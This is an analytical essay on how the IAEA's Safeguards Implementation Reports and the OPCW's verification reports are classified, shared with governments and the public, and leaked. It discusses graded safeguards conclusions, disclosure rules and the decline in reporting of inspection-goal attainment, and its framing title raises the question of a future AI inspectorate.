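# Annual Verification Reports of International Inspectorates: What the IAEA and OPCW Disclose, to Whom, and What an AI Inspectorate Would Need to Report

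## What an inspectorate's annual report is for, and who may read it

An international inspectorate is a body that states set up to check whether they are complying with a treaty. Two of the best known are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that they do not make or keep chemical weapons. Every year, each gives governments a full report on the results of its inspections and the public a shorter one.

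No international inspectorate exists for artificial intelligence. If states create one, they will have to decide what it must report each year and to whom. The IAEA and the OPCW have had their own rules on both questions for decades.

### The two bodies

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA, based in Vienna, verify the promise. Each signs an agreement that follows a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nothing moves between visits. Together, these measures are called safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening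 the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025. Of these, 144 also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. For 2024 the IAEA counted more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The IAEA's permanent staff, called the Secretariat, do this work under a Director General. A Board of Governors of 35 member states oversees them, and such a supervising body is usually called a policy-making organ. All the member states meet as the General Conference.

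The OPCW, in The Hague, does the corresponding job for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had 193 members, called States Parties, at the end of 2018. Its inspectors watch states destroy old weapons and the plants that made them. They also visit ordinary chemical factories whose products or equipment could serve a weapons programme. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) reports 299 inspections at 276 sites in 45 states, excluding OPCW operations in Syria and Iraq. Of these, 241 were visits to industry. The OPCW's structure is fairly close to the IAEA's. Under *Article VIII* of the convention, a Technical Secretariat carries out the inspections, an Executive Council of 41 states supervises the Secretariat, and a Conference of all the States Parties oversees both. Secretariat staff may not take instructions from any government.

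The IAEA and the OPCW each publish a general annual report on all their work. The reports that matter here are the IAEA's Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) and the OPCW's Verification Implementation Report (VIR), which cover only verification and are not released to the public in full.

### Two questions

An inspectorate's annual report can show whether states are keeping their obligations and whether the inspectorate is doing its job well. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had both purposes in mind. The convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, requires the OPCW to give its members "general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification activities".

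A good answer to the first question may not be a good answer to the second, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has 100 plants, and before any inspection an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that one of them is breaking the rules. Inspectorate A visits all 100, and each visit to a plant that is breaking the rules has a 90% chance of detecting it. Inspectorate B visits ten plants picked at random, and its chance of detection on each such visit is only 50%. Neither ever raises a false alarm. At the end of the year, both report, "We found no violations."

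If one plant is guilty, A would still write that sentence 10% of the time. B would write it 95% of the time, because it has a one-in-ten chance of going to the right plant and then a one-in-two chance of noticing anything. So the observer should lower the 20% to about 2% after A's clean report, but only to about 19% after B's.

The number of visits doesn't show how informative B's clean report is. Suppose B had the money to visit all 100 plants but announced each visit two weeks ahead. A guilty manager would have time to hide the evidence, and a visit to a guilty plant would expose it only one time in 20. B would then report as many inspections as A, but its clean report would be exactly as informative as before. A report of cheating can mislead in the other direction, because catching a cheat gives a worrying answer to the first question but rather good evidence on the second.

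The real reports give the most detail on the first question. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (June 2026) summarises part of the SIR. The IAEA had drawn what it calls the broader conclusion for 75 states. It had found no sign that they diverted declared nuclear material or had undeclared material or activities, and so concluded that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It was still evaluating 63 other states with the necessary agreements. It could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several of its facilities, and the EU blamed this on Iran's lack of cooperation.

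"No conclusion" reflects the IAEA's access to a state and is little evidence of the inspectors' skill. The IAEA also draws no conclusion for states that keep an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, a side agreement for states with little nuclear material. The old text suspends the IAEA's right to carry out any verification in those states, of which there were 13 in mid-2025, according to the IAEA.

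The public gets less on the second question. The OPCW gave its overall answer for 2018 in one sentence, which said that the Secretariat met its inspection aims at every inspection. That is a direct claim about performance, but a reader who does not know what the aims were, or how hard they were to meet, can learn little from it. The IAEA has disclosed more about its method. Its 2025 report explained that staff work out every route by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, decide how thoroughly inspectors should cover each route, and set performance targets to match. By the middle of that year they had done this, under a revised procedure, for 45 states. The account of the procedure does not include any state's targets or how often inspectors meet them.

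Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) similarly distinguish, within the IAEA system, the purpose of a safeguards agreement from the technical objective of the procedures inspectors use to detect signs of non-compliance. This distinction matters when interpreting a performance figure, because inspectors could meet every technical objective in a year and still serve the purpose poorly if the objectives were too easy or did not cover the route a cheating state would take.

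Governments also have a practical need to know how good the verification measures were. Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA model agreement, the Board may act against a state when it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone missing, and in doing so it must weigh "the degree of assurance provided by the safeguards measures that have been applied". The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires the OPCW's Secretariat to tell the Executive Council about any problem in carrying out its functions, including doubts about a state's compliance that it could not resolve.

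### The circles of readers

The Secretariat is the smallest group of readers, and its staff do not all see the same information. Under the OPCW's revised confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017), access to confidential information depends on the duties of the post, not rank, and the state concerned gets at least 30 days' notice before a staff member is cleared to see information about it. The inspected state also knows what the inspectors reported about its own sites. Before anyone else sees an inspection report, the Secretariat must, if necessary, rework it into a less sensitive form.

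The next reader is the policy-making organ, which is the Board of Governors at the IAEA and the Executive Council at the OPCW. The cover of the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) shows the Board as its recipient and is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only". The other member states also have a stake in the result, since they gave up a weapon on the understanding that their neighbours would do the same, but most of them have no seat on the supervising organ in a given year.

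The public sees only what each organisation decides to release. At the IAEA, the Board makes that decision every year. The Australian Permanent Mission's *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), the text of Australia's remarks to the Board on 9 June 2026, ends with a request that the Board release the Safeguards Statement for 2025, the short opening part of the SIR, along with some background. The OPCW's Secretariat prepares a separate summary that contains no classified information. Although this summary is public, the OPCW named governments as its first beneficiaries, "especially" those with no representation in The Hague.

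Confidential reports also leak. In June 2026, Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) quoted a confidential report on Iran that the IAEA had just sent to its member states and that Reuters had seen.

### The legal basis for secrecy

The central text for the IAEA is paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153. It requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information that it learns through safeguards. It also prohibits the agency from publishing any information it obtains in applying the agreement, or passing it to any state, organisation or person.

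The ban has two exceptions. The IAEA may give specific information about safeguards in a state to the Board, and to staff who need it for their duties, but only as far as its work requires. It may also publish summarised information on the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and "the States directly concerned agree".

The ban covers information that the IAEA *obtains* under an agreement, which plainly includes the stock of plutonium in a named country. It is less clear whether the ban covers a worldwide figure for how often the IAEA met its own targets, because the Secretariat produces that figure itself and it need not expose anyone. On a narrow reading, paragraph 5 does not cover the figure, but a Board that disliked it could easily prefer a wider reading.

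The chemical convention is more generous to governments. Paragraph 2(b) of the Confidentiality Annex obliges the Secretariat to give all States Parties, as a matter of routine, the data they need to be sure that the others are complying. The list has three items:

- the declarations and annual reports that states submit;
- the general reports on results and effectiveness;
- anything else that the convention requires the OPCW to supply to all of them.

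The OPCW describes this in its policy as an "unconditional" need to know. Every OPCW member has a right to the information, whereas a state on the IAEA's Board *may* receive information under paragraph 5, to the extent necessary.

The two regimes look much more alike in what they disclose to the public. Paragraph 2(c) of the Annex contains the same ban on release, with three exceptions. The OPCW may publish general information on how the convention is working, in line with decisions of the Conference or the Council. It may publish anything about a state with that state's express consent. It may release classified information only through procedures the Conference has approved, in strict conformity with the needs of the convention.

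The OPCW's 2017 policy also closes the gap in the IAEA text, since it restricts information that the organisation has "obtained or generated", which includes figures on the Secretariat's own work. The Director-General may still release unclassified general information that does not relate to any particular state, and the policy mentions summaries of the overall verification programme as something the Conference could add to the list for release. Declassifying a document isn't enough to make it public, because release needs separate approval.

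### Three levels of classification

Under its policy, the OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels, based on how much harm disclosure could do and how much unfair advantage it could give someone.

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to a state, firm or person | General reports on results and effectiveness; routine correspondence; internal working papers |
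| Protected | May cause substantial damage to the same interests | Inspection reports; anomalies at facilities; inspection plans and the goals for a specific facility |
| Highly protected | Would cause serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis; site plans and photographs; process data; customer lists |

State declarations can be at any of the three levels, because the state that provides the information chooses its level. The Director-General chooses the level for documents that the Secretariat writes. The examples in the table are only defaults. For instance, the table lists general reports on effectiveness under the lowest level, but the OPCW issues the VIR in its highly protected series.

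A document's classification level determines how readers must store and handle it, but not who may read it. A highly protected report can lawfully go to all 193 governments if the convention requires it, and an unclassified note can remain internal.

The wording of the lowest classification level deserves some suspicion because it covers information whose disclosure would harm the "effectiveness or credibility" of the convention. A frank account of a bad year for the inspectors would do that, at least for a while, and the Director-General, who is in charge of the inspectors, has the final say on its classification. In deciding whether something is confidential, he must also consider how general information about the convention's working can promote its acceptance and credibility. The policy leaves him to weigh that benefit against the harm.

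### What states and companies want to protect

Both treaties give priority to protecting trade secrets. A chemical inspector may see flow diagrams, reaction conditions, and customers' names and the amounts they buy, any of which a competitor would pay for. The usual remedy is to let states keep sensitive papers locked up at the plant, where inspectors can read them. The IAEA model agreement similarly lets states keep especially sensitive design information on their own premises, where inspectors can examine it without taking a copy to Vienna.

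The second concern is site security, because plans and photographs that help an inspector find a storage vault would also help a thief or a bomber. The inspectorate also has its own interest in secrecy. If B in the invented example published the list of ten plants it meant to visit, or admitted that its visits catch half of what they should, the information would help a guilty manager as well as inform the public. Some secrecy about performance is therefore defensible, but the argument is stronger for plans and single facilities than for totals covering a whole year and many countries.

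The treaty texts don't mention reputation, but the classification criteria in the OPCW policy could cover it, since they include harm to the "interests of a State Party". The plainest example is in the OPCW summary for 2018, which names six of the seven states that had declared stocks of chemical weapons. The seventh had asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information, so it appears as "A State Party", although it had declared its weapons as the convention requires and inspectors had verified their destruction. Under the OPCW policy, a state may not use confidentiality to conceal non-compliance or to block information that the convention says other members must receive. This limit protects governments but gives the public no right to learn which country it was.

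## The IAEA's Safeguards Implementation Report: contents, readers and leaks

Governments may read the whole of the IAEA's annual Safeguards Implementation Report, but only part of it is published. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020, GOV/2020/9) is the best one to study because somebody passed a complete copy to a law blog, so anyone can now compare the whole report with the part that the Board of Governors agreed to publish.

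### From evaluation to release

The report is based on evaluations of individual states. Over the year, the Secretariat evaluates every state where it applies safeguards, comparing the state's own accounts with inspectors' findings, satellite images, trade data and any other information it has. Reviewers then check each evaluation, continuing into the first quarter of the following year. For 2019, the Secretariat completed and reviewed 183 evaluations, and the Director General's report to the Board is dated 29 April 2020.

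On the opening page, the Secretariat asked the Board to take note of the report and to authorise the release of two parts of it, the Safeguards Statement and the longer Background to the Safeguards Statement and Summary. It had made the same requests a year earlier, in the report for 2018. When the Board takes note of a report, it does not endorse or amend the conclusions, which remain the Secretariat's own.

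According to Goldschmidt (2013), in the Carnegie Endowment article *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, the Board usually meets in early June, takes note of the report and authorises the release of part of it. The more detailed and sensitive remainder normally stays with the IAEA's member states, so the readership is wider than the Board named on the cover.

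The IAEA reported its conclusions to the Board in June 2020 and then published the Safeguards Statement for 2019. Its published statements go back at least to the one for 2003.

By that June the full text was already public. DJ posted it on the blog Arms Control Law on 12 May, thirteen days after the date on the cover, saying it came from "a friend acting in the interest of transparency" (DJ 2020, *2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*). The post also included an annex on the facilities under safeguards worldwide. The same site hosts the 2018 report.

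### The graded conclusions

The Safeguards Statement is only two pages long. It gives a conclusion for each group of states, and the wording depends on which agreements the states have in force and how far the Secretariat has got in evaluating them. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows the 1972 model text, covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities.

| States in 2019 | Number | The IAEA's conclusion |
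|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 69 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation unfinished | 62 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 44 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
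| Agreements that cover specified items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The specified material, facilities and items remained in peaceful activities |
| Nuclear-weapon states with voluntary agreements (China, France, Russia, the UK, the US) | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| NPT members with no comprehensive agreement in force | 10 | None |

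The first five rows add up to the 183 states where the IAEA applied safeguards. North Korea is not in the table. The IAEA has carried out no verification there since April 2009 and draws no conclusion about it.

For the broader conclusion, the IAEA must also look for undeclared material. The Secretariat must have evaluated everything it knows about the state's nuclear activities, made whatever extra visits under the additional protocol it considers necessary, and addressed every anomaly and inconsistency. Even then, the conclusion means only that the IAEA looked and found no cause for concern.

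States have a practical reason to want the broader conclusion: once the IAEA has drawn it and made the necessary arrangements, it moves the state to "integrated safeguards". Inspectors can then work less intensively at declared facilities because the IAEA is more confident about the country as a whole. In 2019, 67 of the 69 states with the broader conclusion were under integrated safeguards for all or part of the year.

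The lesser conclusion, that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities, applies to states in very different situations. The 62 states whose evaluation was unfinished included Togo and Fiji, where the IAEA had no nuclear facility to inspect, and also Iran. The 44 states without an additional protocol included Syria, where the IAEA thought it very likely that a destroyed building had been an undeclared reactor. The conclusion is consistent with that finding because it does not cover undeclared material, but a newspaper reader could easily take it to mean that the IAEA had no concerns about Syria.

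The meaning of a grade can also change from one year to the next. In 2019 the Secretariat drew the lesser conclusion for Bhutan and Saudi Arabia, among others, even though they had the old version of the small quantities protocol. By August 2025 the IAEA had stopped drawing any conclusion for such states, saying that the old text badly weakened its ability to reach a credible one and that much time had passed since the Board approved a stricter text in 2005. The Secretariat had become less willing to draw conclusions under the old protocol, though the protocol was no weaker than in 2019. Readers who compare the yearly statements without knowing this could mistake a rise in the number of states without a conclusion for a fall in cooperation.

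### The pages the Board does not release

The two public parts fill the first 21 pages of a report that runs to more than 90.

| Part | Contents | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Safeguards Statement | Yes |
| B | How the Secretariat draws its conclusions; the states in each group by name; Syria, Iran and North Korea; difficulties in general terms; budget totals; status of agreements | Yes |
| C | Results for each group, with notes on single states | No |
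| D | Areas of difficulty, with numbers | No |
| E | Methods, laboratories, equipment, internal quality checks | No |
| F | Money and staff, including the estimated cost of safeguards in each state | No |
| G | Voluntary reporting by states; monitoring of neptunium and americium | No |
| Appendices | Worldwide totals; tables of facilities, inspections and reports for each state | No |

Part B is more informative than its title suggests. It names the states in every group and spends a page or so on what satellite images showed at North Korea's nuclear sites. It is weakest on the obstacles that inspectors met, where the Secretariat wrote that some national authorities have problems with information, access, technical competence, or cooperation and logistics. The only numbers it gave were for states that owed initial reports (19) and states that still had old small quantities protocols (32).

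Part D covers the same four problems with figures for 2019:

- Twenty-three states sent no declarations under their additional protocols, and 16 of them had never sent even the initial one.
- Three states kept inspectors out of areas inside declared facilities that the IAEA considered relevant. One of these cases was resolved during the year.
- Five other states did not provide timely access, or the equipment or services that inspectors needed for planned work.
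- About a fifth of states restricted or delayed the appointment of inspectors, and there were visa problems in about a tenth.
- In 20 states with at least one nuclear facility, the national authority had little ability to check what the operators told it.
- Customs difficulties affected 14% of equipment shipments outside the European Union.

The entry on access is the most serious. The Secretariat wrote that the restrictions "precluded the Agency from verifying that there was no undeclared nuclear material" at the facilities concerned. Part D ends its account of these problems with the statement that the IAEA had found no indication that, in its judgement, gave rise to a proliferation concern. Part B, which is public, contains almost the same statement but omits the facts a reader would need to weigh it, including that inspectors in three states could not look everywhere they wanted to.

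Some of the figures in Part D would be easy to misread. At plants that handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, the IAEA compares the amount recorded in the books with the amount measured. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", and it is rarely zero because no measurement is exact. In 2019, biased or poor measurement or bookkeeping at 21 accounting areas made the differences or their trends statistically significant. The IAEA evaluated the balances of 85 accounting areas that year, so if the 21 were among them, about one in four had this problem. The Secretariat found no sign of diversion at any of them and attributed the differences to measurement problems. A headline about nuclear material missing from 21 places would be literally defensible but badly misleading. That risk is a fair argument for publishing the figure with an explanation, and a weaker argument for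 withholding it.

Part D does not name the states in question, even to governments. A Board member who wanted to know which three states had denied inspectors access would have to ask the Secretariat. Oddly, a note in Part G does name six states, including Armenia and Venezuela, for never answering IAEA letters about neptunium and americium, two elements that reactors produce in small amounts.

The second appendix helps readers interpret the graded conclusions. For each state, it lists the number of facilities, inspections and days staff spent in the field, including travel. In 2019, staff spent no days in the field in 25 of the 69 states with the broader conclusion. Most of these 25 states, including the Holy See, Monaco and Palau, have almost nothing to inspect. But the Philippines had two facilities under safeguards, and Jamaica, Latvia, Tajikistan and Viet Nam had one each. Staff also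 spent no days in the field in 44 of the 62 states with the lesser conclusion and an unfinished evaluation. Iran accounted for 432 of the 466 inspections in those 62 states.

The IAEA can have grounds for a conclusion about a country it didn't visit that year, because it also checks accounts, buys satellite images and studies trade records. A country with one small research reactor may not need a visit every year. But the public pages use the same sentence for the Philippines as for Japan, where IAEA staff spent 2,735 days in the field.

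The cost table in Part F gives another measure of effort. The Secretariat could assign about €125 million of its 2019 spending to particular states. It spent the most on Japan (€20.3 million), followed by Iran (€18.2 million), Canada (€11.9 million) and Germany (€6.3 million), which together made up 45% of the total. About 30 small states cost €26,000 each. The IAEA spent €1.5 million on North Korea, which its inspectors could not enter, to stay ready to return. The entries for Russia and the United States are zero because contributions from outside the regular budget covered the work there.

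Part E is the closest the Secretariat comes to reporting on its own performance. Environmental samples, which are wipes that inspectors take to find traces of nuclear material, took a median of 139 days from collection to evaluation report. Processing time had fallen by 40% over eight years, even though the number of analysis reports had risen by almost 20%. Cameras, measuring instruments and electronic seals had exceeded a target of 99% reliability. The IAEA calculated reliability by comparing system failures with total uses. Quality staff had carried out four internal audits and opened 89 reports on quality, safety and security events.

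These facts describe the organisation but do not show how often inspectors achieved their goals. The report for 2019 omits the share of facilities where inspectors met the inspection goal, which earlier reports included. The Secretariat was then developing performance targets for its state-by-state approach. It had tested them on seven states and was still analysing the results at the end of the year.

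The IAEA's worldwide totals of safeguards effort are effectively public. Its fact sheet for 2019 lists 2,953 verifications in the field and 13,140 days spent on them. The restricted appendix lists 2,179 inspections, 625 checks of facility design and 149 visits under additional protocols, which add up to 2,953, and its figures for days in the field add up to 13,139.5. The numbers of seals, environmental samples, satellite images and cameras also match. The Board withholds details of how the Secretariat divided its effort among states and what hindered that work.

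Specialist journalists also work from the restricted report. Davenport (2020) used the version that the IAEA circulated in April for *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, an article in the magazine Arms Control Today. She gave the correct number of inspections but wrote that the IAEA oversaw over 8% more nuclear material than the year before. The report's totals show growth of 1.7%, from 212,814 to 216,448 "significant quantities", each roughly enough to make a nuclear bomb.

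### The unnamed state

The Secretariat noted in the highlights on the opening page that it could no longer draw the broader conclusion for "one State". Part C names the state as Libya. Someone typed "LIBYA" on the opening page of the copy now online.

The public could have identified Libya as the state that lost the broader conclusion without a leak, by comparing two published lists. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2018* gives 70 states with the broader conclusion, and the statement for 2019 gives 69. Libya appears between Latvia and Lithuania in the *Nuclear Verification* chapter of the IAEA's public annual report for 2018, in a list that corresponds to the states under integrated safeguards, the lighter regime that only states with the broader conclusion can have. In Part B of the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019, which the Board released, Libya is missing from the 69 and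 appears among the 62, between Liberia and Malawi.

The reason is in a note in Part C, not in the lists. Libya had earlier declared nuclear material at a certain location under its additional protocol, and the IAEA's continued inability to verify what Libya told it about the material's current status had "eroded" its ability to apply safeguards to the material effectively. According to the state tables, Libya had two facilities under safeguards, and IAEA staff spent no days in the field there in 2019. Libya still sent its yearly inventories and 23 declarations under the additional protocol, and its safeguards cost the IAEA about €305,000. The conclusion for 2019 that Libya's declared material remained in peaceful activities therefore rested entirely on work done outside the country.

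Another note in Part C concerns a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014 and which the IAEA counts as part of Ukraine. Inspectors did not carry out a planned verification of declared nuclear material there in 2019. Ukraine nevertheless kept the broader conclusion, because the Secretariat evaluated all its other information about the country and found no cause for concern. Libya's case also involved declared material that inspectors could not reach. Perhaps the outcomes differed because Libya's problem had continued for some time while Ukraine's was a single missed activity, but the notes do not give a threshold. A government that reads both notes can ask the Secretariat how much lost access it tolerates before it withdraws a conclusion, a question that would be hard to think of from the lists alone.

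The opening page does not name the State, but Part B identifies it as Libya a few pages later. The Secretariat wrote again, even in the restricted appendix, that "one State" had moved between groups. The anonymity looks more like a drafting habit than a decision about confidentiality.

### The leaked report for 2012

An earlier leak had more effect on public discussion. The full report for 2012 reached the press after the Board's meeting of 3 June 2013, and Goldschmidt analysed it later that month.

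Most commentators turned first to the section on difficulties. Mark Hibbs, also of the Carnegie Endowment, remarked that the report gave late reporting more attention than any earlier one he had seen. Twenty-two states with an additional protocol had submitted no declarations in 2012, including 16 that had never made an initial one. Another 24 had left out some of the declarations they owed, and 53 more had sent some of them late.

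Goldschmidt thought this emphasis missed a larger problem: late accounting reports from states with significant nuclear activities and no additional protocol. In this case the Secretariat had named the states. More than 180 of Brazil's reports, or 18% of the total it owed, had arrived over forty days late. The late reports numbered 20 for Egypt (4%), 16 for Thailand (81%) and two for Syria (100%). The states rank differently by count than by percentage. Brazil has a lot of nuclear material to account for and files about a thousand reports a year, so even a modest rate of lateness produces many late reports, whereas Syria owed only two reports.

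Goldschmidt was more worried about access. According to the report, several states had delayed inspectors, limited their activities, restricted or refused environmental sampling, or denied them access that the IAEA had requested. The Secretariat had also not received timely answers from 71 states to its requests for information or clarification. Goldschmidt argued that an unjustified refusal of access or sampling is by far the most important sign that a state might be hiding something, because inspectors had met such refusals in every recent case of a state later found in breach (North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria). He also noted that the IAEA's glossary counts obstruction of inspectors and interference with safeguards equipment as non-compliance, although the passages he quoted from the report contain no example of interference with equipment.

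Goldschmidt's evidence shows that cheats tend to refuse access, but whether a refusal points to cheating also depends on how often honest states refuse. According to the report for 2019, eight states restricted access or failed to arrange it in time that year, and the IAEA found no proliferation concern in any of them. That suggests refusals are much more common than violations, though the evidence is a little circular because a refusal also reduces the IAEA's chances of finding anything. It supports a weaker version of his conclusion, that a refusal is a good reason to investigate further but a poor basis for an accusation.

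He recommended that the Secretariat name in the report any state that deliberately and without good reason delayed access or sampling. It should also name any state whose problems might point to undeclared material or activities, possibly even in the public part. He wanted the Board to ask for an evaluation of national systems for controlling nuclear material, beginning with states that had already failed to report. The report should also show which states with weak systems had not asked for one of the IAEA's advisory missions. As far as the public knew, he wrote, the reports had mentioned no such missions since the end of 2009.

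The report for 2019 shows that little of this happened. It mentions advisory missions to Belarus and Malaysia, but it does not name the three states that restricted access. Its tables for each state give the number of reports sent but not how late they were, so in this respect governments learned less from it than from the report for 2012. In 2019, 23 states sent no declarations under their additional protocols, against 22 in 2012, and the number that had never sent an initial declaration was 16 in both years. The two reports are hard to compare on answers to the IAEA's questions. The Secretariat counted 71 states in 2012 that did not reply in time, and 21 states in 2019 from which it needed extra effort to get clarification. The drop may reflect better cooperation or just a different way of counting.

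In 2019 the IAEA Secretariat began a programme for the 19 states that still owed initial reports or declarations. It identified the main causes of the delay in each state and drew up a plan to help. Two of the states had sent an overdue initial document by the time of the report. Of the 23 states that sent no declarations in 2019, 21 had small quantities protocols, which are for states with little or no nuclear material. For those 21, a shortage of trained officials seems a more likely explanation than concealment.

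### The report for 2025

The most recent edition, GOV/2026/24, went to the Board's meeting of 8–12 June 2026. Its main figures became public through the remarks of delegations, several of which publish what they tell the Board. The table sets the numbers that the EU gave for 2025 beside those for earlier years, which come from the 2018 and 2019 reports and from the IAEA's own summary for 2024:

| Year | States with both agreements | Broader conclusion | Evaluation unfinished |
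|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 129 | 70 | 59 |
| 2019 | 131 | 69 | 62 |
| 2024 | 137 | 75 | 61 |
| 2025 | 138 | 75 | 63 |

The total for 2025 is the sum of the two groups. It agrees with the count in *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026), a Japanese diplomat's statement of 9 June 2026 from Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna. The diplomat put the number of states with both agreements at 140, after Somalia and Guinea had joined them earlier that year. In the figures for 2024, one state with both agreements falls into neither group.

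The number of states with the broader conclusion has risen slowly, but so has the number eligible for it, and the share has stayed at about 54%. The states that hold it can also change without changing the total. Morocco received it for the first time in 2024. Ukraine, which kept it in 2019 despite the missed verification in Sevastopol, no longer has it. The EU regretted that the IAEA was "again" unable to draw it for Ukraine in 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some previously declared material. The IAEA could still conclude that Ukraine's declared material remained in peaceful activities, and it found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern. It could not draw any conclusion about part of Iran's previously declared material.

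Delegations' remarks are an uneven substitute for the report. In the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), Australia thanked the inspectors for work that had enabled the IAEA "to draw the safeguards conclusion for Ukraine", without mentioning that this was the lesser conclusion. Someone who read only that text could easily think nothing had changed for Ukraine. The text does reveal that the restricted report contains information on the safeguards department's use of AI and a section on nuclear propulsion for naval vessels, which covers talks with Australia about its own programme. Japan welcomed the broader conclusion for itself, which it has received every year since 2004, and called on "all relevant States" to fix problems such as late or missing reports, without saying which states those were or how many.

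The three delegations also spoke about releasing the report. Japan supported its "partial release as proposed", and the EU backed the action the report recommended. None of the three asked for the release of more than the two usual parts.

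## How inspection results dropped out of the IAEA report

The IAEA used to tell governments how often its inspectors met their own standard. In the Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) for 2000, the Secretariat gave that figure for each type of nuclear facility and analysed the failures. In the SIR for 2015, it left the figure out but still reported the number of inspections and the days inspectors spent on them.

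Olli Heinonen (2017) described this change in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, which he presented at a meeting of nuclear-material specialists in California. He had run the IAEA's safeguards department as a Deputy Director General, and by 2017 he was at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an advocacy think tank. He argued that the SIR had gradually changed from a record of performance to a record of output and included more and more about money. He reproduced extracts from the reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015, so his argument relies mostly on numbers and only slightly on his authority as a former insider.

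### The two parts of the inspection goal

The inspection goal had a quantity part and a timeliness part. Inspectors met the quantity part if they had done enough over the accounting period, usually a year, to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. They met the timeliness part if they had checked often enough to notice a sudden diversion soon after it happened.

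For each part, the Secretariat graded every facility against a fixed list of required activities, the Safeguards Criteria. According to Heinonen, the grades worked like this:

| Grade | Quantity part | Timeliness part |
|---|---|---|
| Full attainment | Inspectors satisfied all the criteria for every category of nuclear material at the facility | Inspectors satisfied the criteria for timely detection for every category, and kept to the time limits for resolving anomalies and for repeating the check of the whole inventory |
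| Partial attainment | For every category, they satisfied the criteria that cover the most likely diversion paths | They did the required work in more than 70% of the intervals in which a significant quantity or more was present, and overran neither time limit by more than 30% |
| Non-attainment | They left unfinished any activity needed to cover those paths | They did the required work in less than 70% of the intervals, or overran either limit by more than 30% |

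The length of an interval depended on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It was one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for spent fuel, and a year for material that needed more processing. A site with only spent fuel had four intervals a year. If inspectors missed one, they had covered 75% and could still get a partial grade, but if they missed two they failed. At a plutonium store with twelve intervals, they could miss up to three and still get a partial grade.

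In practice, the IAEA gave more weight to the quantity part when it drew conclusions about diversion. A failure on either part was not evidence that a state had diverted anything. In that case, the Secretariat would confirm the result, look for the cause, ask the state to correct it and judge how much the failure mattered for that year's conclusion.

Even with full attainment, inspectors could miss a diversion, because the criteria specified a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

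### The reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015

The 2000 figures for full attainment show that performance varied a good deal between types of plant:

| Type of facility | Facilities | Quantity part fully attained | Timeliness part fully attained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 182 | 86% | 85% |
| Reprocessing | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Enrichment | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 38 | 34 | 38 |
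| Other | 119 | 109 | 105 |

The row for power reactors has percentages because the counts in Heinonen's copy do not add up. There were 182 reactors, but his three grades sum to 184 for quantity and 172 for timeliness. The percentages printed beside the counts suggest two typing errors. If 156 reactors (not 158) had full attainment on quantity and 14 (not 4) failed on timeliness, both totals come to 182 and the percentages match. With those corrections, inspectors fully attained each part at about 88% of the 352 facilities.

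The Secretariat also reported separately on direct-use material, which a state could make into bomb components without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Inspectors fully attained the quantity part at 88% of the 276 facilities that held it and partially attained it at another 7%. Fifty-eight facilities held direct-use material that had not been irradiated, the most sensitive kind. Inspectors fully attained the quantity part at 93% of these and partially attained it at 2%. At the remaining facilities, about three, they had not finished checking even the most likely diversion paths for this material. A government reading the report would probably want to ask about those three first.

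The report for 2000 also analysed each failure and the reasons for it, without identifying the facility or the country.

In the report for 2010, the Secretariat merged the two parts into one column, the number of facilities "with objectives met". It dropped the separate figures for direct-use material and no longer analysed the failures in the same detail. It also split the results into four tables according to which agreements states had and which conclusion the IAEA had drawn. The largest table covered states under integrated safeguards, the lighter regime for states with the broader conclusion:

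| Type of facility | Evaluated | Objectives met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 163 | 151 | 93% |
| Reprocessing | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Enrichment | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 31 | 23 | 74% |
| Other | 144 | 137 | 95% |
| All | 352 | 323 | 92% |

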